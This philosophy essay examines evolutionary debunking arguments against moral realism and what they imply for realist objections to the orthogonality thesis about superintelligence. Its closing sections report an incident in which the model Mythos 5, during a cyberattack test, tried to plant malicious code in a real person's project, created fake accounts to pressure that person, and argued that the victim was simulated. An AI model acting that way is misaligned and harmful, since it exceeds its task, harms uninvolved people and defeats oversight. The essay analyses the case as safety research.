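A third-factor explanation identifies one thing that both causes our moral beliefs and makes many of them true, so the match between belief and truth is no coincidence. David Enoch's version starts from the premise that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good" (quoted in Vavova, *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*). Creatures who believe that survival is good tend to do what keeps them alive, so selection favours the belief. If survival is in fact good, selection has pushed us towards a true belief, even though the belief's truth played no part in causing it. Street overlooked this possibility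 when she argued that any match would be a coincidence unless selection tracked the moral truth.

In Erik Wielenberg's version, any creature with the mental faculties needed to believe that it has rights does have rights. Those faculties are fairly sophisticated, and evolution gave them to us. On his view, they lead us to believe that we have rights and also guarantee that the belief is true.

Enoch and Wielenberg both rely on a moral premise, but the debunker has questioned all our moral beliefs. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova compares this with a patient whose optometrist warns him that his colour vision may be faulty. The patient points to a chair and answers that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his vision must be fine.

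Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, uses an independence requirement to explain what is wrong with such answers. If you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you should not use your mathematical intuitions to estimate how reliable you still are. You can use what you know about pharmacology, because nothing has called that into question. Koon thinks third-factor explanations violate this requirement. We may find it plausible that goodness depends on well-being, for example, only because well-being intuitively seems good to us, and the debunker doubts that kind of intuition.

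The people Darwin imagined living like hive-bees could say that killing one's brothers is good, that selection favoured believing this, and that they are therefore reliable about it. People with very different values could all vindicate themselves in this way, so a successful vindication is weak evidence of reliability.

However, something similar is true of perception. We can test our eyes against our ears, but as Vavova points out in the earlier paper, if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have no reason to think any of them is reliable. A general demand for independent support would therefore lead to scepticism about almost everything, and the evolutionary story would be irrelevant. Koon's requirement is more limited, because it applies only once we have good evidence that a faculty is unreliable. Whether Enoch and Wielenberg may use their premises then depends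 on whether the evolutionary story is good evidence that our moral judgement is unreliable.

Even if realists may assume moral premises such as "survival is good", those premises don't support many moral beliefs by themselves. Favouring one's own group presumably helped our ancestors survive, but we can't tell from "survival is good" whether such favouritism is right. That premise also doesn't cover obligations, which are Joyce's main concern. Wielenberg's premise about rights is closer to that concern, since rights place demands on other people, but it is also more controversial.

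### Whether reasoning can escape its evolved starting points

Realists could avoid the charge of circularity if they had some moral beliefs that did not come from evolution. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think one such belief is the principle of impartial benevolence, which holds that one individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. Selection can explain why we favour relatives and people who help us in return, but it is hard to see how equal concern for distant strangers would have helped anyone reproduce. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude that we accept the principle because we can reason, which is also why we can do advanced mathematics that was of no use to our ancestors.

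McKay discusses similar arguments by Russ Shafer-Landau and William FitzPatrick. To identify beliefs that evolution has not distorted, Shafer-Landau suggests looking for ones that give no reproductive advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay asks where these beliefs came from instead. If they are chance by-products of evolution, they are no more likely to be true. If they came from culture, they may have spread because they attracted adherents or made societies richer. If our ancestors chose them by careful thought, we need to know why that thinking was a reliable guide to morality.

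This leads McKay to a dilemma. If selection shaped our basic moral intuitions, they probably don't track the truth, because moral truth had no effect on selection. If selection did not shape them, they probably don't track it either, because selection is the main process that makes basic cognitive capacities reliable. So even if Singer and de Lazari-Radek are right that evolution can't explain belief in impartial benevolence, they still need a positive reason to trust it.

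They would say the reason is rational reflection. FitzPatrick describes how this might work. We believe that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because it is cruel and demeaning and deprives them of important goods, and we have learned to recognise that these features make an act wrong. McKay objects that we could not begin to reflect in this way without already having some idea of what makes acts wrong. If that idea came from earlier reflection, the same question arises about that reflection. If it came from our emotional responses, as FitzPatrick sometimes suggests, it came from something evolution shaped.

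A natural argument for impartial benevolence starts from the premises that my suffering matters and that nothing about me makes it more important than anyone else's, and concludes that everyone's suffering matters equally. The reasoning may be excellent, but we would expect selection to produce the belief that my own suffering matters. Street makes this point about contaminated value judgements, and McKay illustrates it with a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data, which he cannot make accurate by thinking carefully.

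FitzPatrick replies that this comparison begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly bad. McKay answers that it assumes only that our starting intuitions are probably misleading, which is what the evolutionary argument is meant to show. I think McKay is right that reflection isn't independent of evolution, though the comparison makes reflection look more passive than it is. By reflecting, we can find conflicts, for example between the belief that suffering is bad and indifference to the suffering of outsiders. But we need a further moral judgement to decide which of the two to give up.

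Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that some moral truths are conceptual, so that anyone who understands the concepts of cruelty and wrongness can know that cruelty is wrong. McKay replies that we can know that a pegasus has wings in the same way, without knowing whether any pegasus exists. If "cruel" implies "wrong", the question of whether any act is really cruel remains open. If "cruel" describes only the behaviour, it is no longer obvious that its connection with wrongness is conceptual.

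McKay also has to explain why his argument does not undermine physics and mathematics, since people in the Pleistocene needed neither. He answers that both grew out of simple beliefs about objects, causes and quantities, which, like the belief about the leopards, were useful only if true. This is plausible for physics, but Clarke-Doane's objection about arithmetic applies to his account of mathematics.

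### Vavova's dilemma

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that the debunker fails whether or not we may use moral premises. If we may, we can assume that pain is bad, observe that selection would have led us to believe this, and use that belief and others like it to correct the rest. If we may not, we cannot show that we are probably mistaken.

Vavova begins her case for the second half of the dilemma by contrasting moral beliefs with beliefs about predators, where the true beliefs are generally also the useful ones. To show that morality is different, the debunker needs a premise she calls Gap, which says that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Most people would accept it. For example, having as many babies as possible might be adaptive, but morality doesn't require it.

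However, that is a moral judgement. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have no idea whether morality requires having as many babies as possible, and so no idea whether Gap is true. Vavova compares this to being asked how likely it is that two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing when you know nothing about the contents of either. She accepts that in this position we would also have no reason to think our moral beliefs true. But the debunker promised evidence that those beliefs are mistaken, and having no reason to think them true is not such evidence.

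Some methods of forming beliefs seem bad whatever the beliefs are about. If you identify the nineteenth US president by drawing a name from a hat containing all 45, you have about a 2% chance of being right, and you can work this out without knowing any history. Vavova replies that you do know something about presidents, namely that the contents of your hat have no connection with who held office. The debunker would have to show that evolution and moral truth are similarly unconnected.

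Koon answers with cases where someone learns that she is unreliable about a subject she knows nothing about. Madeleine, a child, hears about "morphic resonance fields" on television and asks her father whether she is a reliable judge of where they are. When he says no, she has good reason to distrust her judgement, even though she doesn't know what these fields are or whether they exist. One could object that she is relying on her father's knowledge, but in a second case nobody has to know anything about the fields. Marcus finds out that all his beliefs about them came from a microchip that neuroscientists put in his brain to swindle him out of his inheritance, and he too should stop trusting those beliefs.

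Koon's most important case is a roulette wheel on which each pocket corresponds to a different set of beliefs about some subject. The sets largely contradict each other, so most must be largely false. Suppose, to simplify, that there are 37 equally likely pockets and at most one set is right. The chance of getting the right set is then no more than 1 in 37, whichever set it is. The chance is still low if the pockets aren't equally likely, as long as none is very likely. We can work this out without knowing anything about the subject except that selecting a belief doesn't make it true, as it would if pocket 12 were assigned the belief "the ball landed on 12".

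That answers Vavova's general claim, since the calculation needs only the assumption that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. Moral realists hold this, and Vavova allows formal assumptions like this one even when she excludes substantive ones. The remaining issue is whether the evolution of morality resembled roulette.

Koon argues that small changes in our ancestors' genes or environment could have given us very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while bonobos are more peaceful and dominated by coalitions of females. According to the primatologist Richard Wrangham, they diverged because chimpanzees had to compete with gorillas for food and bonobos, on the other side of the Congo River, did not. Koon thinks that if the presence of a few thousand gorillas could make that much difference, we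 too could easily have evolved to find quite different moral codes plausible.

This is suggestive, but it is evidence about the behaviour of apes, not about moral belief. People with different instincts might also reach more similar conclusions after reflection, which would reduce the number of possible outcomes. Koon concedes in a footnote that a few instincts were probably not a matter of chance, including the tendency to see one's own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children. Selection would have favoured these under almost any conditions. They are close to the beliefs that third-factor explanations start from, so the roulette argument is weakest against the beliefs realists most need to defend.

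For those beliefs, Koon argues instead that selection produced our moral instincts to promote cooperation, not to detect moral truths. He imagines that aliens implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient. Obedience might happen to be the highest good, but if we suspend judgement about morality, we shouldn't give that possibility much more weight than any other. Vavova would object that this is no longer an argument from evolution, because if we spread our confidence over all conceivable moralities, any one of them will look improbable, however we came to believe it. The alien case is still persuasive, but I doubt it applies to the belief that pain is bad without some prior view about how likely that belief was to be true.

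Koon also defends debunkers against the charge that their argument undermines itself because evolution may have shaped our views about what we should believe as well as our moral views. Koon imagines that Eric has taken a drug that distorts all his judgements about what he should do or believe. Eric suspends judgement about the moral conclusions he has just reached. He can't fully trust the principle that led him to do this, but that is no reason to go back to trusting those conclusions. This seems right, though it leaves Eric in an odd position, since he can't be confident that he ought to suspend judgement either.

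### Joyce's later positions

Joyce's claims have become more modest. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) describes the most promising debunking argument as one meant to shift the burden of proof, in support of a conclusion about justification. In the example of Jones, Sinclair could use moral assumptions only because the debunker had to prove that moral beliefs were insensitive. If Joyce can shift the burden, the realist has to explain how moral facts could have influenced our beliefs about them.

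In a 2016 reply that Sinclair quotes, Joyce says that we have no believable explanation of this kind. Utilitarians think they have one, but everyone else thinks they are mistaken, and the same goes for Kantians. Joyce suggests that it is a small step to conclude that they are all mistaken. Sinclair answers that we don't need a complete moral theory to begin such an explanation. We learned how perception works by first assuming that we have sense organs and live among physical objects, and then correcting our picture as we went. Realists could similarly start from the rough assumption that goodness has something to do with human needs, and explain how people became sensitive to those needs.

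Joyce would presumably not allow this for every subject. Sinclair himself says that a friend who claims to communicate with ghosts should not be allowed to assume that auntie's ghost lives in the attic. One might think perception is different because we can test our theories of the physical world by their predictions. Sinclair thinks that demanding similar tests in ethics begs the question, because it requires moral theory to be like science. But without some such test, it is hard to tell whether we have corrected a moral starting point or only made it more coherent.

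Joyce also concedes in the 2016 reply that his argument "has teeth only if certain metaethical arguments succeed". He needs to show, for instance, that moral facts are not natural facts and do not depend on our minds. Sinclair objects that if Joyce could rule out every kind of moral fact in this way, he would already have shown that no moral belief is true, and the evolutionary argument would be redundant. This does not follow if Joyce claims only that we lack an account of how we could know moral facts, since there might still be such facts. But the objection does show that evolution contributes less to his conclusion than he suggested in the 2006 book.

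In *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024), Joyce defends error theory, but the evolutionary argument is no longer prominent. In *Morality*, a 2025 review of the book, Morris observes that Joyce "basically excludes" the argument. In *How to Argue for the Error Theory* (2025), Moberger and Olson say that Joyce now criticises his earlier work for relying too heavily on one or two master arguments, and that he instead uses a collection of different ones.

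One of these is the argument from unreliability, according to which moral intuitions are untrustworthy and so cannot justify moral beliefs. Jaquet argues that Joyce's reasons for distrusting moral intuitions fail. He also objects that another, the argument from naturalism, presupposes that the world contains only physical facts. Joyce responded to Jaquet and the other contributors to the symposium on his book in *Replies to Critics* (2025). Even if Joyce is right about intuitions, the argument from unreliability, like the case of John and Sally, leaves open whether the beliefs are false.

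## What the dispute implies for moral-realist objections to the orthogonality thesis

Some moral realists hope that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than ours in almost every domain, would discover moral truths and act on them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls this "natural alignment", since the system would come to share our values without being forced. She thinks natural alignment is possible but would fail if people tried to control the system by coercion. Joyce's argument seems to make the hope less reasonable, because if people have no moral knowledge, it is unclear how a machine they built would get any.

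The hope conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complex goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

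The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses stories about paperclip-maximising superintelligences as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The stories could be unrealistic about the systems people are likely to build even if Bostrom is right about what could exist in principle. The likely systems matter more for deciding how much to worry about AI, so the realist's objection is worth considering even if it shows only that a superintelligence would probably be moral.

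### Four premises

The objection needs all of these premises:

- **Truth:** there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
- **Knowledge:** a superintelligence could know them, and would come to.
- **Motivation:** knowing them would give it a motive to act on them.
- **Priority:** that motive would prevail over its other goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls a similar combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His version has three parts because he combines motivation and priority into the single requirement that any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows the moral truth must act on it. Separating them helps because other desires can outweigh a moral motive. People often feel some motive to keep a promise and break it anyway. Bostrom points out that even if beliefs alone can sometimes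 motivate, an agent with strong enough standing desires could pursue any course of action.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but concedes that it would defeat much of his own case. He argues that a paperclip maximiser would normally refuse to change its goal. It would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems, for example, by the number of paperclips that would result, and the switch would usually mean fewer. It might make an exception if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal. But this reasoning assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind, which the realist denies, and Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular.

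Even if all four premises are true, people might not be safe. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that learns that maximising pleasure is the true morality. It would have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Whether moral knowledge would motivate

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that warnings about superintelligence rely on two different notions of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. But the claim that AI will escape our control involves general intelligence like ours. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too.

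Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. It could give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about what it ought to do. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence only from final goals and so allows a more intelligent system to be better at moral reasoning.

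One objection is that people sometimes change their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But that seems a strained description of someone who gives up a career to work for a cause. Dung's better answer is that people and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and goals might be independent in AI even if they aren't in us.

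Realists can try to close the gap with moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be required necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. Many internalists hold only a conditional version, on which the judgement motivates agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung therefore grants the realist the unconditional version and argues that even this doesn't help.

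Dung's argument relies on amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but are unmoved by it. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could be like this, but she will say that he isn't making sincere moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. She can say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, so strong internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

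Dung does not discuss what this implies for the four premises. A superintelligence could probably know moral truths if that only means being able to give the right answers, but the knowledge might not motivate it. If knowing a moral truth instead means making a sincere judgement that already includes a motive, motivation is guaranteed, but intelligence alone may no longer be enough for knowledge. A realist who uses the first sense in one premise and the second in another is equivocating. To avoid this, she needs a psychological claim, such as that anyone who fully understood what suffering is like would come to care about it. That may be true of most people, but internalism doesn't show that it is true of every possible mind.

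Dung also argues from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and almost any reward can be used. Some video-game systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, so a system can be skilled at pursuing a pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could produce the range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. If only some rewards could, intelligence would place some limits on goals, though not necessarily moral ones.

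### Which premise Joyce's argument affects

Neither Häggström nor Dung discusses evolutionary debunking, but Joyce's conclusion that moral beliefs lack justification bears on the premise about knowledge. If our own ways of forming moral beliefs give us no grounds for them, we need some reason to think that a machine would do better. His conclusion doesn't imply that there are no moral truths, or anything about whether moral knowledge would motivate an agent or override its other goals. Someone who believed in moral truths only because particular moral beliefs seemed justified might become less confident that there are any, but she would have lost a reason to accept that premise without gaining a reason to reject it.

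Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana has a credence of 0.65 that there are moral truths. Assuming at each step that the earlier premises hold, she gives 0.5 to a superintelligence knowing those truths, 0.4 to the knowledge motivating it, and 0.5 to the motive prevailing. Her credence that all four premises are true is 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.065.

If Joyce persuades her to lower her credence that a superintelligence would know the moral truth to 0.1, the product falls to 0.013. If a realist persuades her to raise it to 0.9, the product rises to 0.117. The dispute about debunking could therefore change her answer by a factor of nine. But even if she became certain that a superintelligence would know the moral truth, the product would be only 0.13, because she would still doubt the other premises. None of these figures is the probability that a superintelligence would behave well, since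 its designers might give it good goals even if some of the premises are false.

The credences have to be conditional because the premises aren't independent. The objection needs both moral realism and internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. Multiplying those figures would be a mistake even if one fully trusted the experts, because, as Dung notes, realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism.

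### Why it matters how realists answer Joyce

A realist who successfully answers Joyce has defended human moral knowledge. Whether the same defense applies to a superintelligence depends on the realist's account of how humans acquired that knowledge. The debunking literature is mostly about people, so the following comparison extends it.

Of the realist replies, the appeal to rational reflection offers the most promising objection to the orthogonality thesis. If Singer and de Lazari-Radek are right that we accept impartial benevolence because we can reason, any sufficiently able reasoner could presumably accept it too. A superintelligence would have to know a great deal about mathematics and about what is possible and necessary, none of which it could simply observe. It would be odd if it could work all this out but never work out that suffering is bad. A realist can add that people have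 overcome some of their evolved prejudices by thinking about them.

However, this comparison works only if moral errors show up the way mathematical errors do. A false belief about calculus leads to contradictions or failed predictions, but a consistent paperclip maximiser needn't encounter either. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks he is irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be an excellent planner. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, though sympathetic to realism, thinks reasoning only leads people towards more coherent beliefs. Many sets of moral beliefs are coherent, and on his view nothing neutral marks out the true one. Someone who started in the wrong place might never reach it, so realism doesn't imply that intelligent agents will converge on the moral truth. Chappell thinks people can reasonably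 believe they are on the right track because of where they started, not because they are intelligent.

Third-factor explanations have a similar limitation. Even if Enoch is right that selection gave us a true belief about the value of survival, his explanation gives no reason to expect true moral beliefs from a machine trained to maximise paperclips, which would have a different history. Wielenberg's version, by contrast, covers any creature able to believe that it has rights. A superintelligence could presumably form that belief, and it would then be right about its own rights. It might infer that people have rights for the same reason, but it would still need a motive to respect those rights.

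Naturalism makes it easier to explain how a superintelligence could know moral truths, but harder to explain why those truths would motivate it. If Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser are right that moral truths are facts about which rules make cooperation work, a superintelligence could learn them as it learns economics. But they also say that the power to motivate is not part of what a moral claim means. Suppose Ana accepts their view, raises her credence that a superintelligence would know the moral truths to 0.9, and lowers her credence that this knowledge would motivate it to 0.1. The product is then about 0.029, less than half of what it was before she had any answer to Joyce. The rules also might not favour us, because they benefit agents who need each other's cooperation, and a superintelligence might not need ours.

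So a realist could refute Joyce and still have little reason to expect a superintelligence to be moral. Street's alternative to realism doesn't help either, because if truths about value depend on an agent's own attitudes, a paperclip maximiser that reflected perfectly would learn what follows from valuing paperclips.

### Systems trained on human writing

A superintelligence might start with moral opinions learned from humans. Developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so these models begin with something like our moral opinions. Joyce does not settle whether his argument applies to them, but there is a good case that it does.

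A model trained to predict what people write will learn that people condemn cruelty, whether or not cruelty is wrong. Further training teaches it to give answers that its developers approve of, whether or not those answers are true. If evolution gave people moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true, a machine that copied those beliefs would have no better grounds for them than people do. Like McKay's scientist, it would be reasoning from bad data. It could know what people believe about morality and still have no reason to think they are right.

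A model trained on human writing would also inherit any advantage in our moral starting points. If Enoch is right that these are mostly good, the model's could be too, which would remove Chappell's worry about arbitrary starting points. A machine built without human data would avoid our evolutionary history but still face the debunking problem, because its moral beliefs would have some other cause, and Street's dilemma doesn't depend on the cause being natural selection.

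Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what debunking arguments mean for people who have to choose an AI's values. If an argument like Joyce's shows that all our values are unjustified, and we have no way to correct them, we can't make even a reasonable guess about which values to choose. Telling the AI to work out which moral theory is true and follow it doesn't avoid the problem, because the judgement that this is a good instruction is itself a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too.

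More limited debunking arguments could still affect the choice. Suppose people think that digital minds matter less than humans, but only because our ancestors benefited from favouring their own group. Dale and Saad say there might then be no justification for excluding digital minds' preferences from a procedure for combining preferences. Developers can't avoid the issue by aligning AI with human preferences, since people might want the AI to take such evidence into account.

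Dale and Saad also worry that an AI that behaved well in training might later read a debunking argument and abandon its values. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, because their premises appear throughout much of what a capable system would know. Training the system to accept only good debunking arguments could also go wrong. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might also question any values that people gave it, because it would know that people often influence each other in ways that have little to do with truth.

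They recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little, because a mistaken response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. Human overseers should be able to correct the system later. They also propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4, tuned to be a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality, vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to prevent it. This might help, but three copies of one model share nearly all their training, so an argument that misled one could easily mislead the others.

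This worry is in tension with the usual defence of the orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence would keep its final goal whatever it concluded about morality, as Dung suggests, then a debunking argument couldn't make a well-designed AI abandon good goals. Dale and Saad's concern applies most clearly to systems whose goals depend on their moral beliefs, such as one that aims to do whatever is right. Those are also the systems that a moral discovery could improve. Developers therefore can't easily make an AI open to moral truth without also exposing it to bad moral arguments.

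### Evidence from present models

Recent research suggests that current models know a good deal about what people consider morally relevant. In the MoReBench test, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and leading models' answers covered only about 60–75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the lists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models captured 84–89% of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific by the test's own standards. When they had these points rewritten, the average score for the models' original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

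These results support the premise about knowledge only in its easy sense. The test measures agreement with philosophers, so a model that tracked moral truth and one that tracked only human opinion could get the same score. Much smaller models did almost as well at writing the lists, scoring 81–86%. This suggests that models learn the relevant considerations from text and don't need exceptional intelligence to find them. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models make moral judgements for the right reasons.

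An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about motivation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI systems could carry out cyberattacks and, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), had given them open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into the software project of a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. The agents' attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison 2026).

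AISI published an account of its investigation in October. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulation of the situation. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the attack. After about four additions, the model's answers more often than not described attacking as harmful and outside the task. But when allowed to carry on, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

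This looks like Dung's machine that knows what is wrong and doesn't care, but there is another explanation. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file that many human programmers use to instruct their coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task. If they are right, the model may not have judged the attack harmful while carrying it out. A strong internalist could then say that it had no sincere judgement to act on. The explicit instruction not to attack changed its behaviour far more than the facts about the victim did, so it may have lacked concern for the victim rather than the ability to stop.

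Neither result shows what a superintelligence would do. A realist could say that the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is a failure of rationality, which greater intelligence would remove. It might, but a more intelligent system could become consistent either by acting on its moral judgements or by finding better excuses for ignoring them. The other models Järviniemi and colleagues tested don't show which is more likely. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable Anthropic model. The later Opus 5.5 never tried to, but it suspected much more often that it was taking an alignment test.
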